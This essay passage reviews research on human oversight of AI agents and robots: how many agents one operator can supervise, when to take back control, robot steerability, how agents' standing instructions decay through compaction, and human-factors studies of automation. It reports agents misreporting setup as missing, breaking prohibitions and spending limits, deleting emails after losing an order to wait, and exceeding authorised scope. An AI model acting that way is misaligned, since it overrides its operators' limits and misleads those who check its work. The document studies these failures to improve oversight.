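Even an operator with sound judgement has limited time. Roboticists use the term "fan-out" for the number of robots that one person can effectively direct. Neglect time is how long, on average, the operator can ignore a robot before its performance drops below an acceptable level. Interaction time is how long she needs to bring it back up. The formula is

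fan-out = neglect time / interaction time + 1

Suppose a coding agent can work for 15 minutes before it needs 5 minutes of the operator's attention. While it works, she can attend to three others, so she can direct four. Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues (2005), in *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments*, present this number as an upper limit for identical robots that work independently. The limit also depends on how good the work has to be. If a higher standard meant checking each agent after 5 minutes, she could direct only two. Crandall and colleagues add that a robot's performance may keep falling after the operator turns to it, while she works out what it has been doing.

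With four agents, the operator in the example has no idle minute. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, cite several studies in which people performed markedly worse once they were busy more than 70% of the time. Keeping below that limit would leave her with fewer than three agents. Cummings and Mitchell also point out that machines have to wait. Two may need help at once, so one waits in a queue. Or one may need help without the operator realising it. They add both kinds of waiting to the formula:

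fan-out = neglect time / (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

If each coding agent waits 1 minute in the queue and spends 4 minutes in trouble before the operator notices, the number of agents one operator can manage falls from 4 to 2.5.

To measure these waits, Cummings and Mitchell had 12 people each supervise four simulated unmanned aircraft on a mission against enemy air defences. The aircraft flew themselves, while the operators changed plans when something unexpected happened and, in most versions, gave the orders to arm and fire. Waits caused by lost awareness averaged 264 seconds, against 35 for queues and 82 for working out and sending a solution. Including the waits reduced the predicted number of aircraft one operator could manage by 36% to 67% in the busier sessions, depending on the decision support provided.

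More automation did not remove the problem. The 36% drop occurred in the most automated version, in which the aircraft armed and fired automatically unless the operator vetoed the action within 30 seconds. In another version, the computer suggested ways to spread out the work, and operators became so absorbed in improving the schedule that they lost track of the aircraft. Only three people used each version, so the differences between versions are uncertain. But lost awareness was the largest source of delay at both levels of workload.

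An operator may also misjudge how long a machine can manage alone. Perkins, Johnson and colleagues (2025), in *Fan-Out Revisited*, separate the time a robot can work by itself from the time its operator believes it can. In their study, the two most common fan-out models overestimated how many robots people could handle, and their own model predicts a greater shortfall as the gap between belief and ability widens. If an agent can work alone for 15 minutes, an operator who checks on it after 5 wastes her time, while one who waits 30 may find that it has spent the last 15 stuck or doing damage.

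### When to take control back

The discussion so far has treated each decision separately, but one mistake by an agent can lead to another. Yan, Roze and colleagues (2026), in *When Should a Human Take Back Control?*, describe a recorded session in which a coding agent looked for a script in the wrong place, although its earlier search had shown where it was. The agent later reported that some setup was missing, although the source it had inspected contained it. If errors cluster like this, the first may be a reason to take over before the next.

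Yan and colleagues tested whether past incidents help predict later ones, using logs of coding agents and runs from a benchmark of multi-step tasks. Adding the history of incidents improved the predictions in both. The researchers call the analysis exploratory, and their test set of coding sessions contained only 52 incidents.

The model then assumes that each incident temporarily raises the rate of further incidents. If every incident directly causes half of another on average, one incident leads to two in total, counting itself and all that follow from it. The model also assumes that checking weakens this effect. If checking halved it, the total would fall to about 1.33, though new incidents could still arise independently. The supervisor chooses between an autonomous mode and one in which a person directs the work with the AI's help and decides how much to check. The second mode costs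 more to run, and each handover adds a cost. In autonomous mode, the AI pursues the same project benefits as the supervisor but does not take incidents into account.

In a simulation, Yan and colleagues trained a policy to decide when to switch control between a human and an AI, and scored it on project quality, cost and risk together. When the AI started in charge, the policy scored −93.6, compared with −98.1 for leaving the AI in charge throughout. When the human started in charge, the policy scored −94.7, compared with −96.0 for keeping the human in charge throughout. The policy tended to give the human control after a cluster of incidents and return it to the AI after a period with few incidents.

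How long the human is in charge depends heavily on the assumed numbers. In runs that started in autonomous mode, she was in charge 46% of the time at the standard strength of clustering, less than 1% at half that strength, and 74% at one and a half times that strength. Raising the fixed cost of human control from 25% below the standard value to 25% above it cut her share of the time from 76% to 14%. An organisation that used such a model could therefore justify very different amounts of human control by changing its estimate of what a person's time costs.

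The benefits of taking over also depend on the human's judgement. Yan and colleagues describe her as "costly but reliable" and assume that her checking works. They leave out emergency stops. The policy sets only how likely a switch is at each moment, so if the average wait is ten minutes, the chance of a takeover within the first minute is under 10%. They also assume that the supervisor learns of every incident promptly, but slowness to notice trouble caused most of the waiting in Cummings and Mitchell's experiment. Yan and colleagues acknowledge that such delays can let incidents build up before anyone takes over.

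## Experiments on whether systems follow commands

An operator who spots a mistake in time still depends on the system to act on her correction. Researchers have tested how well robots, image generators and language agents do this by giving them commands and comparing the results with the commands.

The best early result comes from *Interactive Language* (Lynch, Wahid and colleagues, 2022), in which Google researchers trained a robot arm to push eight plastic blocks around a board in response to ordinary English. They estimate that it carried out 93.5% of 87,000 different commands, such as "separate the red star and the red circle". A person could change the instruction at any moment, because the arm chose a new movement five times a second based on the latest camera images and words. In one demonstration, someone spent five minutes guiding the blocks into a precise shape using only language.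 One person could also direct several arms at once.

To collect training data, ten people operated four robot arms by remote control for 2,700 hours, moving the blocks into lines, squares and other arrangements without resetting the board between them. Then 64 annotators watched the videos, picked out short stretches of purposeful movement and wrote a command describing each one. The researchers trained a neural network to copy the resulting 299,000 demonstrations, which lasted 5.8 seconds on average.

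The 87,000 commands in the headline figure were the same descriptions the annotators wrote, so the figure measures how well the arm followed the kinds of command it had trained on. The arm also worked in a limited setting, where it moved a rod across a flat surface and could correct a misplaced block by pushing it back. For longer goals, such as making a smiley face, the person kept control over the result but had to supply the plan and watch for errors.

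### Changing a robot's instructions midway

More recent robots handle bowls, drawers and oven doors, but they often continue the old task when a person changes the instruction. Chen and colleagues, who proposed measuring in bits how much an instruction affects a robot, tested OpenVLA-OFT, MolmoAct and π0.5, three vision-language-action models released in 2025. Such models are neural networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. All three had success rates above 90% in a simulated scene when the instruction stayed the same throughout.

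The researchers then let a robot begin one task and switched the instruction partway through. They tested switches at several moments in each of ten tasks, with each of the other nine as the new goal, and gave the robot ten attempts at every combination. The steerability score is the share of attempts in which the robot completed the new task. OpenVLA-OFT scored 0.25, MolmoAct 0.30 and π0.5 0.40. Late switches were harder than early ones because an arm that has already gripped one object has to let go of it before picking up another.

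Chen and colleagues attribute these failures to demonstrations recorded one task at a time, which let a robot ignore the words once it has started a task. Lynch and colleagues' operators went from one arrangement to the next without a reset, so their recordings probably include many similar positions followed by different movements. This may be why their robot responded so well to corrections, although neither study tested the idea.

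*ReSteer* addresses the problem by adding training examples in which the same position leads to different movements under different instructions. The researchers look for positions where the instruction has little influence on the movement. From each, a program plots a short path to a similar position in a recording of another task, for instance from reaching for a bowl to reaching for a bottle. The researchers add this path to the training data, labelled with the other task's instruction. The retrained model then practises switching tasks, and the researchers train it again on its successful attempts. In simulation this raised π0.5's steerability by about 10 percentage points. If steerability started at 0.40, about half of the switches still failed.

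The gain was larger on a real arm in a mock kitchen, where the tasks were to put a bowl on a shelf or in the sink, store a tea bag in a drawer and close an oven. With no extra training, π0.5 completed 7% of the mid-task switches. Training on ordinary demonstrations of the four tasks raised this to only 33%, even though the robot completed 90% of single tasks. Adding the switching examples raised success on switches to 73%, while single-task success fell to 85%.

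These figures seem to rest on few trials, since every result in a breakdown of five individual switches is a multiple of 20%. The averages in that breakdown are 24%, 40% and 84%. It also shows that the original robot always managed to switch from closing the oven to putting the bowl on the shelf, but never did after training on ordinary demonstrations.

### Finding a command that works

An operator whose command fails will usually try different words. Jeong, Swamy and Bajcsy (2026), in *Learning What to Say to Your VLA*, found that instructions with similar meanings can produce very different behaviour, and that it is hard to tell in advance which will work. No wording helps if the robot ignores language or lacks the skill, for example if it is asked to pour from a cup but has only learned to pick things up and put them down.

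Jeong and colleagues had a program test reworded instructions on the robot, then trained a second AI model to choose the wording as each task went on. With this help, MolmoAct2, a 2026 successor to MolmoAct, sorted cubes successfully in 77% of attempts, up from 40%. The robot had not changed, so the original instruction had produced only about half as many successes as were possible with better wording.

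Rewording could also hurt performance. In tests of π0.5 on a real arm, the second model reworded the instruction in 61% of the cases where the original would have worked better. A stricter threshold cut this to 2%. The researchers could set that threshold because they had test runs showing where rewording hurt performance. Someone using a robot at home would not have those runs.

Another approach is to train robots on more kinds of command. In *Steerable Vision-Language-Action Policies for Embodied Reasoning and Hierarchical Control*, Chen, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) used AI models to relabel existing recordings, turning 38,000 task descriptions into nearly 2 million commands at different levels of detail. A person then directed a robot trained on these commands, changing the command at most once every two seconds.

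| Kind of command | Example | Where it worked best |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Task or subtask | "Put the carrot in the pot"; "reach for the carrot" | Familiar parts of a task |
| Motion | "Move left" | Tasks involving spatial relations; the best single kind overall |
| Point or path | "Pick up the object at" a marked spot | Objects the robot did not know by name |

A person who could mix all of these kinds of command succeeded in nearly 100% of attempts, and no single kind did as well. That person stood in for an ideal operator, so the result shows what expert direction can achieve. In a separate test, with an AI model giving the commands, the robot mistook a vegetable for a hammer. A supervisor limited to subtasks could only repeat "reach for the hammer", and the robot would make the same mistake again. With motion commands available, the AI model could send "move right and up to the hammer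 handle".

The operator gets better compliance here by giving more detailed commands, but telling an arm to move left is close to steering it by hand. She needs such commands only when a general one fails, but she cannot attend to other robots while giving them, so she can manage fewer robots at once. An AI model can give the detailed commands instead. Chen, Bhatia and colleagues let Gemini 3 direct the robot, which did better when Gemini could use every kind of command than when it could give only subtasks. The operator then relies on Gemini to notice the robot's errors.

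### What one sentence can correct

In *What Can One Sentence Fix?*, Kwon, Ortega-Kral and colleagues (2026) asked which failures a person could correct without retraining the robot. They ran OpenVLA-OFT and π0.5 on 90 unfamiliar tasks and, for each model, sorted the failed instructions into four groups.

| Failure | Example | OpenVLA-OFT | π0.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Misunderstood the task | Asked for the middle bowl in a row, takes the one in the middle of the camera image | 47% | 50% |
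| Picked the wrong object | Asked for the milk, takes a can | 25% | 22% |
| Misjudged a movement | Grasps a few centimetres off | 23% | 22% |
| Abandoned the plan | Completes the first step and drops the next | 5% | 7% |

Their method handles only misjudged movements. A person watches a failed attempt and writes a sentence such as "move down more in 1 to 2 seconds". A language model converts this into a direction, a rough size and a time, and the software adds a small push to the robot's own movement at that point. In simulation, these corrections turned 65 of 139 failures on familiar tasks into successes, and 33 of 328 on unfamiliar ones.

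The researchers also moved the base of a real arm, which made it miss its grasps. One sentence for each failing batch of ten trials raised the arm's success at picking up and placing a familiar object from 10 in 30 to 30 in 30. With a new object, success rose from 2 in 30 to 24 in 30. Success at folding a shirt and stacking boxes stayed at 0 in 30, because the arm never got further than one step.

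Human judgement seems to have mattered, since GPT-5 mini was given the same failures and up to ten tries at writing a correction, but rescued none. However, the researchers wrote the successful corrections themselves, and a single annotator sorted all the failures. A correction can also cause new failures when the robot's errors vary. When Kwon and colleagues applied one correction to all 50 attempts at putting a mug in a microwave, it rescued 5 of 9 failures but spoiled 8 of 41 successes.

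Words may still be able to correct the other three quarters of failures. Anyone watching could have said "the other bowl", which a push to the arm cannot convey. A robot that accepts pointing commands could have used that correction. In many of these failures, then, the operator knows what to say but the robot cannot receive the instruction.

### Describing a picture to the model that made it

Vafa and colleagues measured the steerability gap on its own by having an image model produce a picture, then asking a participant to get the same model to make it again. Because the model had already made the picture, any shortfall came from steering. The 277 participants worked on 554 goal images in total, with five attempts at each, and could revise their description after seeing each result.

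Other people rated 60% of the results unsatisfactory and were very satisfied with only 10%. The fifth attempt was closer to the goal than the first in 62% of cases, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

Some of the participants' improvement was luck. The researchers gave a language model each participant's first description and asked for variations, without showing it the goal or any other image. When the model had as many tries as the participant, its best variation achieved 52% of the improvement of participants' best attempts. With 20 tries, its best variation achieved 87%.

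The model was also part of the problem. Raters judged that 54% of the first descriptions, and 62% of the last, fitted the goal image better than they fitted the image the model had made from them. Participants had often described what they wanted well enough for another person to recognise it, but the model had not followed their descriptions.

Choosing pictures worked better than rewriting descriptions. In a further experiment with 500 people, some participants typed one description, then in each round either picked one of two variations the model offered or kept the current image. After the researchers trained the system to offer more useful variations, the final image was closer to the goal than the first in 74% of cases, compared with 55% for people who kept rewriting.

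A choice among three pictures carries at most 1.6 bits of information, far less than a new description can, but the model always acted on the choice. Participants also didn't have to put visual details into words. However, they could move only in directions the model offered.

All ten image models date from 2022 to 2024, and the experiment with suggestions used Stable Diffusion 1.4, from 2022, so the percentages may not hold for current image generators. Vafa and colleagues also ran a smaller test on five language models from 2024. Participants tried to make a model produce a particular headline without using the words that were new in it, and raters were very satisfied with 17% of the results.

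### How a standing instruction loses force

Experiments from 2026 more closely resemble an operator's work with an agent, because they test whether the agent still follows an instruction many steps after receiving it. A language model works from its context, which is the text of the conversation so far. For an agent, that text includes the files it has opened and the output of the commands it has run, so the operator's instruction may be one line among thousands.

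*Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) summarises earlier experiments in which models drifted from their instructions within eight rounds of conversation. One proposed cause is that attention, the mechanism by which a model weighs the parts of its context, gives the original instruction relatively less weight as more text is added.

Training can reduce the drift. *DIAL* (2026) describes a model trained to follow instructions about what its answers should include. When the instruction came only at the start of a ten-turn conversation, the model's score had fallen to 0.75 by the tenth turn. A version trained on examples that included earlier turns scored between 1.33 and 1.49 throughout. As with the robots, the first model failed partly because its training data lacked the situation it later faced.

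Prohibitions seem to be the commands AI agents are most likely to stop following. *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents* (2026) reports that, in 4,416 trials with simulated tools, agents followed prohibitions less reliably as the context grew but kept following instructions to act. An agent told to run the tests and to leave the login code alone would be more likely to break the second instruction. The operator would also be less likely to notice that failure, because a small change to one more file is harder to spot than missing test results.

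An instruction can also disappear from the context. When the text grows too long, the agent's software replaces it with a summary, a step called compaction. According to *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026), about one rule in three was missing after the first compaction and about two in three after the tenth. In real coding sessions, compaction dropped instructions about how to work and what not to touch six times more often than instructions about what to build.

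Losing these rules affects what agents do. *Governance Decay* (2026) gave seven models a rule, a long stretch of harmless work and then a request that would break the rule. Violations of a $100 spending limit were 43 percentage points more common with compaction than without it. *Lost in Context Compaction* (2026) illustrates the danger with an agent that loses an order to wait and deletes ten emails. It proposes extracting such rules and keeping them separate from the summary.

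Sometimes the instruction was unclear from the start. *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) tested agents that had to invest a budget in a simulation. GPT-5-Mini sometimes strayed from its goal when its standing instructions left one requirement about the budget implicit, but kept to the goal consistently when the instructions stated that requirement. Stating it made little difference to most other models.

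### Storing corrections as typed entries

Tran, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Structured Authority Injection*, keep the operator's corrections outside the conversation. The operator submits each correction as a form with fixed fields, and a server rejects it if a field is missing or invalid. Each time the agent plans, the software puts the list of accepted corrections at the top of everything the agent reads. The agent cannot edit this list. Compacting the conversation should not remove the corrections, since the software adds them again each time.

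Each entry is a constraint, a priority or a strategy. A constraint sets a limit, such as giving no more jobs to a robot whose battery is failing, and lasts until the operator lifts it or the job ends. A priority makes a job more urgent and lapses when the job is done. A strategy sets how the robots should work together and lasts for either a fixed number of planning rounds or the whole mission. If entries conflict, constraints override priorities, and priorities override strategies.

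Tran and colleagues tested nine language models, mostly from 2024 and 2025, as planners for teams of simulated robots. They ran each model through eight scenarios with and without a typed entry, five times each. The table shows their results averaged across the models.

| What the entry dealt with | Type | Tasks completed without it | Tasks completed with it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| An urgent medical job far away | Priority | 92% | 94% |
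| Spreading robots over two zones | Strategy | 89% | 94% |
| An urgent job and two zones together | Priority and strategy | 91% | 100% |
| A search job that appears midway | Priority | 83% | 78% |
| A job in a sealed room | Constraint | 42% | 72% |
| Jobs that only some robots can do | Constraint | 92% | 92% |
| A narrow corridor | Strategy | 79% | 66% |
| Two cargo jobs that each need several robots | Strategy | 78% | 78% |

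The corridor row leaves out DeepSeek-R1, which reached its output limit before assigning any work when it had the entry.

Individual results varied widely around the averages. In the 71 comparisons between a model's results with and without an entry, the entry improved results in 18, worsened them in 13 and made no difference in 40. With an entry, GPT-OSS-20B went from completing none of the tasks in the two-zone scenario to completing all of them, while ASI1 went from 80% to none in tests where the search job appeared midway. Neither a model's size nor its family predicted whether it would benefit, so Tran and colleagues recommend testing each model before relying on the method.

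The test cannot show that typed entries work better than ordinary sentences, because in the runs without an entry the agent received no instruction. An agent told about the sealed room has an obvious advantage over one that wasn't, whatever the format. A fairer comparison would give the other agents the same information in a chat message. The agent also received the entry before it made its first plan, so the test is weak evidence of how well an agent keeps following a correction made halfway through.

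An agent can read a constraint and still break it, because the server checks the operator's form but not the agent's plan. In 2026 tests, some of the most capable agents did not reliably stay within the scope their operators had authorised.

### What benchmarks leave out

Developers usually compare agents on benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks with automatic scoring. Benchmarks can miss a loss of control entirely. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* forced compaction at various lengths and found that task scores barely changed, even though compaction was removing rules. A coding benchmark typically checks whether the finished program works, so the agent that opened the login code against its operator's instructions could still get full marks. In real sessions, many of the user's instructions exist only in the conversation, so if a summary drops them, the agent has no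 other copy.

Benchmark tasks may also be too short. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) projects that success falls from 42% on tasks of 8 steps, typical of one common benchmark, to 24% on tasks of 100 steps. These figures are extrapolated from a formula rather than measured, so actual agents could do better or worse.

Experiments on steering come closer to real use, but they still make the operator's job easier in some ways. Vafa and colleagues' participants had the goal image in front of them, whereas the developer with the blog hadn't thought about comments from closed accounts until the agent left them out. Chen and colleagues knew when they had switched a robot's instruction and checked every time whether it had responded, which an operator with other work to do might not do.

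In other ways the experiments may make steering seem harder than it is. People who use the same agent every day can learn which wordings work and which mistakes to expect. But Vafa and colleagues recruited paid volunteers online, whose median time on a survey task was between 9 and 15 minutes.

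## Experiments on people who supervise automation

For decades, psychologists and engineers have studied whether operators, mostly pilots, drivers and control-room staff, notice a failure and deal with it in time. Tests on machines can't show this. The experiments test awareness and intervention, the two conditions of control that depend most on the person.

### Bainbridge's ironies of automation

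Much of this research goes back to *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), a five-page paper about what happens to the operators of industrial plants once computers make the routine adjustments. Bainbridge argued that a designer who thinks people are unreliable will automate as much as possible, leaving the operator with whatever the designer couldn't work out how to automate. The operator also has to monitor whether the system is working and take over, or call someone who can, when it isn't.

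Taking over from automation requires manual skill. Experienced operators bring a process to a new level with a few smooth actions, while beginners overshoot and then overcorrect. Because this skill fades without use, an expert who has spent months watching a screen may perform like a beginner. She then can't easily tell whether a strange reading comes from a fault in the process or from her own clumsy correction. The fault probably also calls for unusual actions, which take more skill than normal operation.

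The operator also has to know how the plant behaves, and people learn and remember this by using the knowledge. Bainbridge reported a concern that the automated plants of the time relied on skills their staff had learned under manual control, which later generations wouldn't have.

Even a skilled and knowledgeable operator needs an up-to-date picture of the process. Bainbridge noted that manual operators might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the plant was doing. An operator who has to take over at once has no time for this and must act on very little information.

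Bainbridge thought people were badly suited to monitoring automation as well as to taking over from it. Vigilance experiments had found that even highly motivated people can't pay attention for more than about half an hour to a display on which little happens. An alarm can do the monitoring, but someone still has to notice if the alarm breaks. Making operators keep a log doesn't ensure that they pay attention, because people can write down numbers without taking them in. Automatic control can also hide a fault by compensating for it. If a controller keeps opening a valve to make up for a leak, the pressure will look normal until the valve can open no further.

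Companies install computers to make certain decisions faster or better than people can, then ask a person to check those decisions. The operator can't repeat the computer's work in real time, so she can only judge whether the results look acceptable. If the company automated the decision because human judgement wasn't good enough, it isn't clear why her judgement should settle a disagreement with the computer.

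Bainbridge recommended automatic shutdown wherever stopping is simple and cheap. Where it isn't, as with an aircraft in flight, operators need regular practice, either controlling the process by hand for part of each shift or using a simulator. But simulators can't reproduce faults that nobody has foreseen. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful systems, which rarely need anyone to step in, may need the most spending on training.

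She cited experiments but did not measure how large these losses are. Some of them matter less for software, because a developer can often stop a coding agent and spend an hour reading before acting, which the operator of an overheating reactor can't do. The checking problem still applies fully, since an agent can write code much faster than a developer can read it.

### Losing awareness out of the loop

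An operator's "situation awareness" is their picture of what is going on, which includes noticing the relevant facts, understanding them and anticipating what will happen next. People who only watch an automated system often lose some of this awareness and then struggle when they have to take over, which engineers call the out-of-the-loop performance problem.

*Out-of-the-loop performance problem and level of control in automation* (Endsley and Kiris, 1995) reports an experiment in which people did a navigation task with an expert system, a program that applies specialists' rules. The system took on different shares of the decision-making in different versions of the task, then failed, and participants had to decide without it. Low awareness of the situation was associated with slower decisions after the failure. How much awareness participants lost depended heavily on how much control they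 had kept while the system was working.

Fading skills, complacency and poorer feedback could all have explained the result. Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely cause was that operators now passively received an answer instead of working out what to do. If that is right, giving an operator more information won't fully restore her awareness, because she also needs to make some of the decisions.

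*Task partitioning effects in semi-automated human–machine system performance* (2013) supports the same conclusion. It compared partial with full automation in a targeting task, and people responded faster to what they were monitoring when the pilot kept the final decision.

High-level command seems to fit this advice, since the person decides and the machine acts. But a further experiment by Endsley and David Kaber suggests that keeping the decisions may not be enough. In *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), thirty people did a simulated control task with the work divided between person and computer in various ways. They benefited most from having the computer carry out the actions while it worked, but people who had not been carrying out the actions themselves recovered less well when it failed. Performance was also worse when person and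 computer both proposed options than when only one of them did. An operator who plans jointly with an agent might therefore be more aware of the situation but end up with a worse plan.

### The lumberjack effect

These experiments were small and used different tasks, so researchers have tried to find a pattern across them. In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues defend a meta-analysis that three of them published with another researcher in 2014, covering 18 studies. Its main finding is that the more a machine does, the better things go while it works and the worse they go when it fails. They call this the lumberjack effect, after the saying that taller trees fall harder.

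Each of the 18 studies compared at least two degrees of automation. The meta-analysis ranked both the degrees and the results from lowest to highest, then used Kendall's tau to measure how well the two rankings matched. Tau is +1 if every increase in automation came with a higher result, −1 if every increase came with a lower one, and 0 if there was no consistent direction.

| What the studies measured | Number of studies | Average tau |
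| --- | --- | --- |
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance by hand after it broke down | 9 | −0.34 |
| Workload, as people rated it | 12 | −0.24 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |

The gain in routine performance is the best supported of these results. Five of the nine studies of breakdowns found that people did worse after more automation. The findings on workload varied widely, and in two studies people reported considerably more work as automation increased. Awareness fell in five studies, rose in two and did not change in four.

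The averages don't show how much better or worse people did. A study scored 0.82 if only the highest of three degrees of automation gave significantly better results, whether the improvement was a second or an hour. Differences that were not statistically significant counted as ties. For example, Cummings and Mitchell's experiment with simulated aircraft, which had three people for each version, contributed a zero for performance even though people seemed to do worse with the most automated version.

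The losses appear to grow most when the machine goes from analysing information to choosing actions. Six studies compared systems on either side of this boundary. The average for routine performance rose to +0.68, and the average for performance after a breakdown fell to −0.90. The second figure is less reliable because only two of the six studies measured performance after a breakdown, and the same three researchers ran both. Still, it is consistent with Endsley and Kiris's explanation, since choosing an action forces a person to think about the situation.

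A coding agent is well past this boundary because it usually chooses its own solution. Its operator still chooses the goal and may approve a plan, but these experiments don't show whether that protects her awareness as well as choosing individual actions does.

The meta-analysis found no safe medium level of automation, though some engineers had hoped that one would avoid the trade-off. Each increase in automation seemed to add some risk. Whether that risk is worth taking depends on how often the machine fails. Suppose one agent saves a developer 10 minutes more per job than another, but she needs 2 hours to recover from each of its failures instead of 40 minutes. If both fail equally often, the first agent saves her more time overall as long as fewer than one job in eight goes wrong. If a failure destroys something she can't replace, even a much lower rate may be too high.

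### Nuclear crews who showed no trade-off

Most of the 18 studies used students as participants. In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) tested the lumberjack effect on licensed operating crews in a full-scale simulator of a nuclear power plant. The crews worked through test procedures for the plant's pressure relief system, either by hand or with one of three degrees of help from a computerised procedure system. A valve failed to close in each scenario.

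More automation did not make the crews significantly worse at dealing with the valve or reduce their workload, but it did raise their awareness. Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that the lumberjack model was of little use to designers of complex systems.

Wickens and colleagues made five objections. The most important is that the experiment tested the wrong kind of failure. The valve that failed was part of the plant, while the procedure system worked properly throughout. A computer that helps people handle faults might well improve their response to a fault in the plant, but the lumberjack effect concerns what happens when the computer itself gives bad advice or stops working.

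Both kinds of failure occur with coding agents. A website might crash for an unrelated reason while an agent is working on it, in which case the agent could help find the cause, or the agent might have caused the crash. Jamieson and Skraaning's result is somewhat reassuring about the unrelated crash, but it doesn't show whether an operator would notice the agent's own mistake.

The objection about awareness is also strong. The crews rated how important various measurements were to the state of the plant. Wickens and colleagues point out that someone can know that a valve's position is important without knowing whether the valve is open. The ratings may partly have measured general knowledge of the plant.

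There were also only eight crews, and each worked at every degree of automation. Suppose high automation really slowed three crews in four. A researcher who simply counted the slower crews would need at least seven of the eight to reach significance at the usual 5% level, and would get that result only 37% of the time. An analysis that used the length of each delay would do somewhat better, but could still easily miss a real effect.

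Wickens and colleagues also objected that the experiment did not measure routine performance, so it could not show a trade-off between routine performance and performance when automation fails. They also thought Jamieson and Skraaning gave too little weight to what the operators said. When asked directly about being out of the loop, the crews gave answers consistent with the lumberjack effect. People can misjudge their own performance, but these answers were more direct evidence on the question than the valve was.

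In *The Harder They Fall* (2020), Jamieson and Skraaning answered all five objections and kept their sceptical conclusion. They give a more general reason for it in a response to Kaber, arguing that complex technological systems differ in kind from simple ones and are essentially unpredictable. They therefore distrust predictions of how people will perform in such systems. This is a fair reason for caution about applying results from student experiments to nuclear plants, but it also makes it hard to apply results from a nuclear experiment to software development.

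Metzger and Parasuraman (2005) found only weak support for the lumberjack effect in an experiment with 20 experienced air traffic controllers. A program that predicted conflicts between aircraft helped the controllers when it worked. When it was unreliable, they seemed to do worse than without it, but the difference could have been due to chance.

Settling the dispute would take an experiment with far more than eight crews, in which trained staff do realistic work, the automation itself fails, and researchers measure what the staff know about the system's current state. One difficulty is that each crew can be surprised only once, because people who have seen one failure will be looking for the next.

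### What people do with the attention they save

Awareness rose with automation in the nuclear simulator and fell in the navigation task. How people use their spare attention may explain some of the difference. The nuclear crews had one job. If a computer takes over part of that job, people can use the time to study the rest more closely.

Studies of driving support this explanation. *Effects of adaptive cruise control and highly automated driving* (2014), a review, compared manual driving with driving cars that control their own speed and cars that also steer. Drivers of automated cars could be more aware of the road than manual drivers if they had a reason to watch it, but they were less aware when they turned to other tasks. In *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*, Vasta and Biondi (2025) still described the research on partly automated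 cars as mixed. Some studies had found that drivers looked away from the road much more often, but others had not.

Users of coding agents resemble the distracted drivers more than the nuclear crews. The developers in Park and colleagues' study planned other tasks or watched YouTube while their agents worked. Agents are useful in large part because they free people to do other things. An operator could use the freed time to study the project, but then the agent would save her much less time.

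Careful checking can even take more work than automation saves. Bainbridge cites a 1980 study in which operators performed worse with computer assistance. They still made all the decisions themselves, so checking the computer's decisions added to their work.

Displays that show operators what the automation is doing might make checking easier. Skraaning and Jamieson (2019) tested such displays in *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle*. The displays helped when the automation controlled individual components, but the benefits did not reappear in the third experiment, where the automation carried out whole procedures. They therefore warn against assuming that such displays will help with automation that acts more like an agent. A coding agent's activity log is such a display, and the developer moving her blog missed the lost comments even though she had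 read part of the log.

### Calling a play

Most of the experiments so far gave each person a fixed share of the work. In ordinary delegation, a manager can leave one job entirely to an employee and give detailed instructions for the next. In 2007 Christopher Miller and Raja Parasuraman proposed a delegation interface that would let operators do the same with machines. They called it Playbook, after the set of rehearsed moves a sports coach chooses from.

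The operator calls a play by name, such as a search of an area by several unmanned aircraft, and the system works out the details. She can also open the play and settle some details, for example by choosing which aircraft go or ruling out a route. The operator and the system must share a model of the task that divides each job into smaller ones, so that she can give instructions at any level and the system can match them to the right part of the task. This approach aims to improve expression by letting her be specific about what matters to her and brief about the rest.

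Parasuraman and colleagues had already tested the idea in experiments published in 2005, using RoboFlag, a simulated game of capture the flag. Each participant directed up to eight robots against an equal number of opponents. Depending on the version of the interface, participants could call automated plays, send robots to chosen points by hand, or do both. When the opponents switched unpredictably between attack and defence, participants won more often and faster if they could do both.

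A choice of commands adds little when the opponents always behave the same way, because a designer can pick the best kind in advance. But if the opponents change, a play that suited the last attack may not suit the next, and the person needs a way to adjust it. The person who steered Chen, Bhatia and colleagues' robot arm also did better with a mixture of general and detailed commands than with any single kind. The two results come from very different machines, which makes the advantage of mixing levels more credible.

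However, choosing how to command is extra work, because the operator has to decide whether a play will do, which details to change and when to take over a robot by hand. Miller and Parasuraman argued that delegation could keep this workload manageable, which is a weaker claim than that delegation reduces it. The extra work may noticeably lower the number of machines an operator can direct. If choosing the level of command adds a minute to each 5-minute interaction with agents that work alone for 15 minutes, her limit drops from four agents to three and a half.

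An operator may also spend too much effort deciding how to direct the machines. In Cummings and Mitchell's experiment, operators lost track of their aircraft while improving the schedule. A flexible interface gives people more plans to improve, so it seems best suited to changing situations in which the operator has few machines or plenty of time.

In the game RoboFlag, the robots are visible and the score is clear, so players could quickly see that a play was failing and call another. A software agent accepts an even wider range of commands, from "move the blog" to the wording of a single line, but its mistakes can stay hidden for weeks. The game is therefore a better test of the benefits of flexible command than of the operator's awareness.

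### Feeling in control

Automation can also change people's sense of agency, the feeling that they are causing what happens. Psychologists can measure this by asking people how much control they felt, or indirectly by asking them to judge time.

The indirect method relies on an illusion called intentional binding, in which the gap between a deliberate action and its effect seems shorter than it is. Suppose a pilot presses a button and a signal follows 500 milliseconds later. She estimates the gap at 400 milliseconds when she chose the manoeuvre herself, and at 480 when she confirmed one that the autopilot chose. Researchers would take the weaker illusion in the second case as a sign that she felt less responsible for the autopilot's manoeuvre.

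Bruno Berberian and colleagues used this method in 2012 with people supervising a simulated aircraft under different autopilot settings. The size of the illusion was closely related to the level of automation, and the feeling of control weakened as the autopilot did more. The time judgements also agreed with people's direct reports of how much control they felt.

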